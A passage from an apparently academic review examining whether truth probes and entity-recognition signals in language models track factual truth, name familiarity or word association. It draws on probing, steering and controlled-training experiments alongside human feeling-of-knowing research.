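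The retrained probe could also keep its old classifications for two mundane reasons. The hidden states of invented statements may be far from those of real ones, which would let the probe accept the invented statements without rejecting any more true ones. Or the probe may fail to learn the new label. A fairer comparison would place the 100 statements before the real one, save the resulting hidden states, and apply the original probe to them. If the probe's classifications stayed the same while the model's answers changed, that would be evidence of a stable internal record.

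The prompting figures are also ambiguous, because an answer of "neither true nor false" counted as a withdrawal. After 100 statements about made-up places, a model may answer as though the real city were made up too, without losing any knowledge of it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that invented statements do have distinctive hidden states. Using much the same material with 16 models, they trained separate linear probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined their scores. This classified statements better than ordinary two-way probes, which often confidently labelled invented statements true or false even though the researchers let them abstain when a score was inconclusive. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, which they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of a single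 scale.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret "neither" as a sign that the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its denial, but it could equally mean that the names are unfamiliar to the model. Every "neither" statement in their data contains invented names, and every true or false one contains real names, so unfamiliarity and lack of knowledge coincide perfectly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names need further validation as a substitute for facts a model hasn't learned. A statement giving Obama's shoe size would help separate the two explanations, because his name is familiar but the model has probably never learned the fact. If the "neither" probe flagged that statement, it would be detecting more than unfamiliar names.

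Under either interpretation, a probe can use a strong signal that has little to do with truth, which may partly explain why unassociated hallucinations are so easy to detect.

### Negation

Marks and Tegmark, who proposed a single direction for truth in 2023, worried that their probes might be measuring how probable a sentence was. They used negation to separate the two. "Paris is in France" is both truer and more probable than "Paris is in Japan". But after "Paris is not in", "France" may still be more probable than "Japan", even though it makes the sentence false. Among their negated statements about cities, the true ones did tend to be less probable than the false ones. They also trained probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were much worse at telling true statements from false ones than probes trained on true and false statements.

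A probe that read association strength alone would fail on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did. But a probe could handle negation and still rely on association strength, by accepting sentences that affirm a strong association or deny a weak one.

| Statement | Association | Verdict under this rule | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Honolulu | strong | true | true |
| Obama was not born in Honolulu | strong | false | false |
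| Obama was born in Lisbon | weak | false | false |
| Obama was not born in Lisbon | weak | true | true |
| Obama was born in Chicago | strong | true | false |
| Obama was not born in Chicago | strong | false | true |

The rule fails only on the last two rows, and random swaps rarely produce statements like those. A probe could therefore get a perfect score on a negation test without distinguishing a person's birthplace from another city linked to them.

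Whether probes generalize to negated statements depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low bar. But a probe that read only association strength would score close to 0, because the strongly associated pairs are the false ones in negated statements.

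This helps explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to inconsistency inside weaker models. Haller and colleagues attribute it to the trained probe, because a new probe trained on negated statements had as high an AUROC as before. Both explanations can be right, since a weaker model may represent the truth of affirmative and negated statements along different directions, so a probe trained on either kind works well on that kind and fails on the other.

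Bao and colleagues also tested whether their probes were detecting only which words a statement contained. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, which still lets some information about the words reach the final hidden state. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights, and all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights. So the signal comes from what the model learned in training, which includes associations as well as facts.

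Their probes, trained on simple statements, also transferred to MMLU, where they were tested on a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 2,850 questions. They generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, and false worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference. Familiarity with the subject cannot explain this result, because each question appears with both a right and a wrong answer. However, the result could still reflect how strongly each answer is associated with the question.

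The same probes were less effective at filtering answers to TriviaQA questions. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55% of them were correct. The best probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Subject familiarity could have contributed to this result, as in other tests on a model's own answers.

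### Truth in fiction and under instructions to lie

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in *The Lord of the Rings* and false as history. A probe that reads real-world truth should classify it as false, while one that reads association strength or knowledge of the fact should classify it as true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes about 1,200 statements about fiction in a larger set that also covers definitions, facts about the world, logic and ethics. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements in true and false pairs, with instructions to make the false ones sound plausible.

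On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any of the five types worked well on the others. The transfer to fiction suggests that these probes respond to what the model has learned to treat as correct in a given setting rather than to whether Frodo existed. The transfer doesn't distinguish knowledge from association, because Frodo and Mordor are strongly linked. Plausible false statements reduce that problem, but the researchers did not match the true and false versions for association strength.

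The probes failed in two other situations, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One involved sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had endorsed a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the expert's answer with cases where it kept its own. Each pair used the same question and the same description of the expert, so subject familiarity was the same. However, this tests honesty more than truth, since the model's original answer may have been wrong.

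In the other situation, Ying and colleagues preceded Azaria and Mitchell's statements with an instruction to play a dishonest person. A false statement now complied with the instruction, so they labelled false statements honest and true ones lies. With these reversed labels, a probe that read only factual truth or only association strength would score close to 0, while a probe that read whether the speaker was doing what the user expected would score close to 1. The actual score was near 0.55, which fits none of these. The instruction seems to have changed the hidden states so much that the probe's usual direction no longer separated the statements, even though the subjects, objects and facts were the same.

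Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, also found that instructions, even a simple request to judge correctness, can change how well a probe generalises. They report that truth directions also vary with the layer and the task, appearing in earlier layers for facts and in later ones for reasoning.

Ying and colleagues nevertheless argue against abandoning the idea of a general truth direction. When they trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement together, it did well on each, including the two kinds of lying. They propose that a model has a spectrum of truth directions, some general and others useful only in one domain, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of both. To find the narrow ones, they removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still worked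 in their own domains, but their performance fell towards chance elsewhere.

The evidence for the general direction is limited because Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new statements from domains already included in its training data. It is less clear that the same direction would work for other kinds of lies. The model also may not use this direction. When the researchers pushed the hidden states along domain-specific directions, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

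Chatbot training also weakened the connection between types of truth. In the base model counterpart of Llama 3.3 70B, which had no chatbot training, probes for the other types detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chatbot version, the AUROC fell to 0.62. A change in training can therefore alter what a probe detects even when the facts in the test stay the same.

### Plausible falsehoods

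None of these tests deliberately matches false statements to true ones for how readily the model would produce them. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) set out to do this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got nearly the same results. But they objected that many of the false statements, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", were too easy to reject.

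To make harder false statements, the researchers took each true statement and replaced its last part with every other value in the table, such as every other country for a city. The model under test computed the perplexity of each candidate, and the researchers sampled false statements at random, favouring those with low perplexity. They also dropped a fact if the true version was not among the candidates with the lowest perplexity, reasoning that the model probably didn't know it. In a table of birthplaces, this procedure would tend to keep Obama only if "Honolulu" had one of the lowest perplexities, and to pair him with a false birthplace like "Chicago" instead of "Lisbon".

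This design comes closer than the others to holding association strength fixed. It also holds subject familiarity fixed, and the filter removes many facts that the model has not learned. Association strength is matched only roughly, because an answer may have low perplexity just because it is common, without any special link to the subject. For example, "New York" is a fairly probable birthplace for almost anyone.

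Servedio and colleagues made a second, more realistic set by turning the models' answers to questions into statements. They conclude that their results on two models only partly support the earlier findings, and that generalising to text the models had written remained difficult. One would expect this if random swaps had made the original task too easy. But it does not prove that association strength was the reason, since statements written by a model also differ from table entries in style and subject matter.

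### Ranking answers to one question

Another way to remove subject familiarity is to compare answers only with other answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. For each question they then calculated

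$$K = \frac{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

This is essentially an AUROC for one question. A probe that read only subject familiarity would get no pairs right.

Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe with three scores based on the model's output. Two used the answer's probability, with and without a correction for length. The third was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and every type of question. It beat the best of the other scores by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

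In one example, the question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so it did not simply follow the association that dominated the model's output. But the question contains the word "Volvo", so the probe could have followed the association between that word and the correct answers instead.

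The strongest evidence comes from questions for which the model never produced the correct answer. For 9% of all questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it. Many of those wrong answers should have been strongly associated with the subject, because the model had produced them. This result is hard to explain if the probe reads the same associations that drive the model's output. However, the model may link two names strongly when both appear in its input, even if it does not produce the second when given only the first, just as people recognise many names they cannot recall.

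The probe's training gives another reason for caution. Each correct example was the model's most probable answer, while each incorrect one came from more random sampling, so the probe might have learned to prefer tidy, standard-looking answers. The correct answers that the researchers added came from a database with standard names. This kind of shortcut can matter, as a test on a different model shows. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose a correct answer from four candidates on 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer was complete was correct on 35. Short names offer fewer such clues than worked solutions, but a similar baseline would make Gekhman and colleagues' result more convincing.

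The practical benefit was modest. Taking the most probable word at each step answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%. When the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time.

### Which explanations remain

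Experiments that keep the subject fixed and change the truth are stronger evidence than those that make text less familiar, because they can eliminate a rival explanation. Making text less familiar shows that a probe works only if the model recognises what a statement is about, which would be true whether the probe read knowledge or association. The table shows which of the two main rival explanations could, by itself, produce a good score on each test. It leaves out the work of Dies and colleagues, who kept all four quantities fixed in the statements they scored.

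| Test | Subject familiarity | Association strength |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, reworded (Haller and colleagues) | no | yes |
| Invented and real names (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | yes | yes |
| Affirmative and negated statements (Marks and Tegmark; Bao and colleagues) | no | only in combination with "not" |
| Five types of truth (Ying and colleagues) | unlikely | partly |
| Plausible falsehoods (Servedio and colleagues) | no | less easily |
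| Answers to one question (Gekhman and colleagues) | no | partly |

Subject familiarity therefore does not fully explain the scores of probes trained on balanced statements, but it could still account for much of the score of a probe trained on one answer per question.

Association strength is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The negation results rule out its simplest form for the larger models, and Gekhman and colleagues' results make it unlikely that probes merely copy the associations behind the model's output. But the probes that passed the negation tests were evaluated mostly on random falsehoods, and the earlier findings only partly held up when Servedio and colleagues used plausible ones.

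The model's knowledge of the fact could explain a good score in every row of the table. The experiments hardly separate this knowledge from truth, because researchers mostly choose facts that a model is likely to have learned correctly. The main exception is fiction, where the probes classified as true what the model had learned from the story.

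## Interventions on entity-recognition signals inside the model

A probe's score on controlled statements shows what information a hidden state contains, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing a signal inside the model and seeing whether its answers change. Most of this work concerns signals that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Psychologists have long studied a similar judgement in people.

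### The human feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still feel sure they could pick it out of a list. Psychologists call this judgement the feeling of knowing. In the standard procedure, which Joseph Hart introduced in 1965, participants try to recall an answer, estimate their chance of recognising it among several options, and then take a recognition test. Their estimates are moderately accurate.

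Hart believed that people can detect directly whether an answer is in memory, but most later researchers think people infer it from cues. Lynne Reder and Janet Metcalfe argued that the main cue is the familiarity of the question. Reder showed participants words that later appeared in general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words made participants more likely to think they knew the answers, but no more likely to recall or recognise them. In a similar study of arithmetic, practice on 25 + 39 made people more likely to think they knew the answer to 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen.

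Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind when people search their memory, whether or not it is right. In one experiment, participants studied strings of letters and later recalled as many as they could. Both correct and wrong letters raised the feeling of knowing. The number of letters recalled predicted later recognition about as well as the participants' own judgements did, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.55. On this account, the feeling is usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is correct.

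The feeling of knowing can also mislead. When Koriat asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in, nobody was right and 42% named a wrong state. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% of them did. When asked about the College of William and Mary, which was less familiar to them, nobody gave an answer and their feeling of knowing was suitably weak.

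Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, separated the two accounts with questions in sets of four. One set contained the questions of who composed the music for "Swan Lake" and who choreographed it, plus the same two questions about "The Legend of Joseph", a much less familiar ballet. People can name more composers than choreographers, so changing the profession changed how many candidate answers came to mind, while changing the ballet changed how familiar the question was. Questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects were about equally hard.

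Forty students estimated their chance of recognising each answer, on a scale from 25% to 100%. The estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45% when many candidates were available and 38% when few were, and this difference appeared mainly for familiar subjects. Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that both accounts are partly right. In their view, familiarity first affects whether a person searches memory, and what the search turns up then adds to the feeling. The evidence is clearer for familiarity than for the number of candidates, because the questions with more candidates were also somewhat easier.

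The three accounts correspond roughly to what a probe might read. Reder and Metcalfe's cue is close to subject familiarity. Koriat's is closer to association strength, since wrong candidates count as much as right ones. Hart's direct detection would require knowledge of the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also draws a behavioural parallel between the feeling of knowing and cases where a language model can verify an answer it fails to recall.

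### Latents for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder helps researchers find signals in a model without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $h$ by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, and $a_j$ is its activation. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state and the use of many directions at once, so most activations are zero for any given token. Training needs no labels. Researchers work out afterwards what each dictionary entry, called a latent, responds to by looking at the text that activates it. They can also add a multiple of $d_j$ to the hidden state, which is called steering, and see how the model's output changes.

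Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* to look for signals that a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's small open Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

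They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name. For each latent, they calculated how often it was active on known entities and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones, or the reverse. A latent active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find general signals, they took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latents for which that score was highest.

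The best latent for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan", and on the made-up film "20 Angry Men" but not on "12 Angry Men". The latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and those for known entities less often.

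The researchers next steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined some of these even without steering. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and could make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer under this steering. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

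Steering also changed how the model retrieved facts. Some attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. This may help explain Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors, where blocking attention to the subject barely changed the answer.

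Ferrando and colleagues describe the latents as a possible form of self-knowledge. In the ICLR 2025 abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?*, they wrote that the result "shows that models can have self-knowledge", and in another version that it "suggests that models might". The weaker claim is safer, because the model usually knows several facts about a name that appears often in its training text. The paper's labels therefore don't separate familiarity with a name from knowledge of particular facts.

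### A latent that predicts wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that could predict wrong answers. They used Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, and took its hidden states just before it began to answer. They left out refusals, and they dropped all the basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them. The best latent separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

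This latent seems to respond to more than unfamiliar names, since the fire report does not depend on any obscure name. But this does not show that the latent detects missing knowledge of a particular fact, because the correct answers and errors again came from different questions.

Familiarity alone could produce the whole score. Suppose half the questions are about well-known entities and half are about obscure ones, and the model answers 73% of the first half correctly and 27% of the second. A signal that only distinguished well-known from obscure entities would flag 73% of the errors and 27% of the correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. A better test would compare questions about the same film, such as one about its director that the model gets right and one about its release year that it gets wrong. If the latent still predicted the errors after controlling for how hard each kind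 of fact is, it would depend on more than familiarity with the title.

### The known-entity circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A set of features, which are much like latents, leads the model to respond that it doesn't have enough information. These "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress them and the model answers.

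The model does not recognize the name "Michael Batkin", so nothing suppresses its default refusal when it is asked which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin played chess. Without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it would have guessed a sport. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

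The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Without any intervention, the model also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

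The Karpathy error resembles the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Karpathy is familiar and strongly associated with deep learning, the topic of the paper, but the model apparently did not know a paper he had written. The error also resembles Koriat's Yale question, where a familiar name made people expect to recognise an answer they didn't know.

Anthropic's researchers are unsure whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the entities in the question. They see the Karpathy case as some evidence of guessing, which fits Reder and Metcalfe's account better than Hart's.

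### How much steering can prove

To get interesting effects in Claude, the researchers needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also used strong steering, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Such a large change could affect behaviour through mechanisms the model doesn't normally use.

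Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on Ferrando and colleagues' latents in Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the strong steering effect of the unknown-entity latent, but it disappeared almost entirely when they kept the latent within the range it takes on ordinary questions. They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the latent's value from the unknown one to the known one. They measured the result as

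$$\rho = \frac{\text{refusals on known entities after copying} - \text{refusals before copying}}{\text{refusals on unknown entities} - \text{refusals on known entities}}.$$

If the model refused 70% of questions about unknown entities and 20% about known ones, and copying raised the rate for known entities to 25%, $\rho$ would be 0.1. A value of 1 would mean the latent alone could reproduce the whole difference. Che and Li found that either published latent reproduced only a small fraction of it. A separate direction for refusing instructions did work at natural values, so the test can detect real effects.

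Another of their experiments comes closer to separating a familiar name from the facts attached to it. The model answered questions more accurately when they used an entity's common name rather than a rare alias. Copying the known-entity latent's value from the common name to the alias did not recover the lost accuracy. So the latent alone does not make stored facts available, though it may help when other signals are present.

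Che and Li also tried a broader signal, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal into a question strongly affected refusals, but removing it from a question that normally produced a refusal had little effect. One explanation is that other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removal had more effect and copying had less, which suggests that the signal contributes to refusals but isn't enough to cause them alone. A weak result for one latent therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses familiarity.

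Steering can also make a model refuse without changing any internal estimate of what it knows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* decomposes a refusal direction into latents for hedging, politeness and apology. The direction's causal effect comes from only one of these, which writes the opening word of a refusal. The dictionary of latents contained none that marked invented answers. A detector built from a refusal direction might therefore detect an upcoming polite refusal but miss confident errors.

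Other 2026 work that Che and Li cite also distinguishes detection from control. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects made-up entities can differ from the one that steers refusals. Vicentino repeated the work on a Qwen model and found that steering a single feature did not improve the model's calibration and that removing several increased hallucinations.

### From familiar names to particular facts

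A model that recognizes a name often doesn't know every fact about it. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) built a dataset of films, songs, cities and football players. Gemma 2 2B had only partial knowledge of 1,865 of the 3,669 entities, so the researchers labelled each fact separately. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model answered.

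A fact counted as "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable predictions than in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse was true. The table gives the probes' results on test facts. The baseline is the accuracy of guessing without the hidden state.

| Model | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
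| Gemma 2 2B | 0.90 | 82.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 82.9% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.55 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.84 | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.86 | 82.7% | 74.6% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 79.4% | 67.4% |

Tamoyan and colleagues note that the improvement over the baseline grows with model size in the Pythia family. But the baseline is lower for the larger models because their known and forgotten facts are more evenly balanced. AUROC, which this balance doesn't affect, hardly changes above 1.4 billion parameters, so the safer conclusion is that the signal needs a model of some minimum size.

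The high scores are less informative about hallucinations than they look. If a model's first choice for Obama's birthplace were "Chicago" and its second were "Honolulu", the fact would still count as known. Forgotten facts are those whose correct answer is among the least likely words in the vocabulary. The probe therefore mostly has to separate facts the model at least partly knows from facts it would almost never produce.

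Labelling facts separately is still better than labelling whole entities. However, the reported scores pool all facts, and about half the entities were entirely known or entirely forgotten. A probe could do well on those entities by reading subject familiarity, and improve on the rest by learning which kinds of fact are hard, such as exact dates. It would be much more informative to report scores for only the 1,865 mixed entities, comparing known and forgotten facts within each entity and across the same relations.

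Putting an unrelated sentence before the question lowered Gemma 2 2B's probe accuracy only from 82% to 79%. Examples about other entities lowered it to 75%, and examples of other facts about the same entity lowered it to 65%. This pattern hints at an effect like the one in Reder's experiments, where seeing part of a question beforehand made people overestimate what they knew. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probe began classifying too many facts as known, and the examples may have made the hidden states unlike those the probe was trained on.

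Tamoyan and colleagues say they do not know which parts of the model build or use the signal. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, looked for those parts in Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and measured its feeling of knowing by the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". They scrambled the subject's tokens, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layer recovered the judgement.

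The judgement recovered most strongly about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier research had found factual associations about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues think the later peak suggests that the model evaluates its stored knowledge rather than just recalling a fact.

A late peak does not show that the model has checked whether it knows the answer. It may simply reflect information about which entity is in the question, which can also take effect late. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) swapped hidden states between prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". In early layers, swapping the state at the country's name changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while swapping the state at the end of the prompt almost never did. The pattern reversed in late layers. In Llama-3-8B, country information at the final position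 began to control the answer around layer 20 of 32.

Fu and colleagues also trained the models on new facts. Accuracy rose for all seven models, but the AUROC of the yes–no judgement fell for six. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.74 to 0.52, while its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. If the judgement reliably tracked stored facts, it should have changed as they did. But in a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of training lowered accuracy on questions the model had not seen, from 67% to 55%. Some of the drop in AUROC may therefore be a general side effect of the training.

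### Whether a truth probe reads these signals

The interventions are good evidence that models contain signals related to familiarity and that changing these signals can change whether a model answers. Che and Li's results leave it uncertain how much individual latents matter in ordinary use. A truth probe might still read something else, since it usually takes its input from the end of an answer rather than the end of a name.

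The easiest check is to compute the cosine between the probe's weights and the familiarity direction from the same layer. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a value of 0.3 would be far too large to be chance.

A cosine near 0 would not clear the probe, however, because the model may carry the same familiarity information along several directions. Deleting the familiarity direction from the hidden state doesn't solve this problem if it happens at the probe's own layer. The deletion gives

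$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d, \qquad w \cdot h' - w \cdot h = -(d \cdot h)(w \cdot d),$$

so if $w$ and $d$ are perpendicular, the probe's score can't change. A more informative test would edit the signal earlier, at the subject's name, and let the later layers recompute the hidden state that the probe reads. The new value should come from a real name, as in Che and Li's tests, and an edit of the same size along a random direction would show how much any disturbance affects the probe.

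A change in the probe's score could mean that the probe reads familiarity or that the edit stopped the model from retrieving the fact. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity signal reduces attention to the name, which could prevent retrieval. Matched statements can help separate these explanations. If the probe reads familiarity, making Obama look unknown should lower the raw scores of the Honolulu and Lisbon sentences by about the same amount. If the edit interrupted retrieval, the Honolulu score should fall towards the Lisbon score. Repeating the edit with the model's attention held at its original values would show how much of the change came from interrupted retrieval.

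## Experiments that control what the model was taught

Most of the evidence so far depends on guesses about what a model has learned. Nobody can count how often a model read that Obama was born in Honolulu, so researchers rely on stand-ins, such as Wikipedia page views or whether the model answers correctly. If researchers instead teach the model facts they invented, they know which sentences it was trained on and how many times, and can test more directly whether it learned those facts. But a sentence that teaches a fact also makes its subject more familiar and links the subject to the object, so controlled teaching can separate these effects only if the test questions are designed to do so.

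### Jacoby's process dissociation

Psychologists have the same problem with people, because studying an item increases both its familiarity and the chance of recollecting it. Larry Jacoby's solution was to design a task in which the two lead to opposite answers. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes a 1989 experiment in which participants read aloud 40 non-famous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. The experimenters told them that none of these names was famous, then asked them to judge the fame of these and other names. A name from the list could seem famous because it was familiar, unless the participant remembered where it came from. Participants who had read the list with full attention were less likely to mistake old names for famous ones than new names, while those who had done a second task as they read were more likely to.

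In 1991 Jacoby used this idea to develop a method for measuring both processes, called process dissociation. Participants read some words or solved them as anagrams, then heard a second set of words. In the inclusion test, they had to say "old" to words from either set. In the exclusion test, they had to say "old" only to words they had heard. A participant who recollects reading a word will say "old" in the first test and "new" in the second. A participant who finds the word familiar but can't recollect its source will tend to say "old" in both.

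Let $R$ be the probability of recollection and $F$ the probability that the word seems familiar enough to call old. If the two are independent, the shares of "old" responses to words from the first set are

$$I = R + F(1-R) \quad \text{(inclusion)}, \qquad E = F(1-R) \quad \text{(exclusion)}.$$

Subtracting gives $R = I - E$, and then $F = E/(1-R)$. Suppose participants say "old" to 80% of these words in the inclusion test and 30% in the exclusion test. Then $R$ is 0.5 and $F$ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If another group, distracted during the experiment, says "old" to 68% and 48%, $R$ is only 0.2 but $F$ is still 0.6.

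Jacoby took this kind of pattern as evidence for two processes. In a review of 20 studies, conditions such as divided attention changed the estimate of $R$ by 0.24 on average and the estimate of $F$ by only 0.002. But the independence assumption is controversial. Curran and Hintzman found that the two estimates were correlated, and that longer study raised recollection but seemed to lower familiarity. Jacoby replied that their instructions had encouraged a different strategy, and he got results consistent with independence after changing the instructions.

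The method also assumes that familiarity works the same way in both tests. A language model may also tend to respond "yes" to anything, which would look like familiarity unless researchers also test answers the model was not trained on.

### Recognition comes before recall

In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) ran an early experiment with controlled exposure. He trained 19 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training data, presenting each sentence one, two or three times. To test recognition, he compared a studied sentence with a new one and counted the model as correct if it gave the studied sentence the higher probability. To test recall, he gave the model the first half of a sentence and had it complete the sentence.

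Almost all the models recognised the sentences very accurately after one exposure. Accuracy stayed high even when the alternative differed from the studied sentence by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Most models needed three exposures to recall the sentences almost perfectly. When Orhan continued training one model on news articles, its recall dropped sharply within about ten updates, while its recognition of ordinary sentences lasted much longer.

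The models also recognised strings of random words after one exposure, so a string doesn't have to be meaningful or true for a model to recognise it. A probe that read this kind of recognition would be detecting whether the model had seen a particular string of words.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested facts instead of wording. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained models of two sizes from each of four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama). At every stage of training, they asked the models to produce the answer ("What is the cure?") and to verify it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). Neither type of question appeared in the training data.

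All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce the answers. More training usually closed this gap, but never in the smallest Phi model. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, their ability to produce the answers collapsed. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

A single graded memory could produce early verification and later recall, because verification is the easier test. The order therefore doesn't show that verification relies on familiarity and recall on recollection. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct name, 0.001 to a wrong alternative and 0.3 to some other wrong name. It will choose the correct name over the alternative, but produce the other wrong name when it answers freely.

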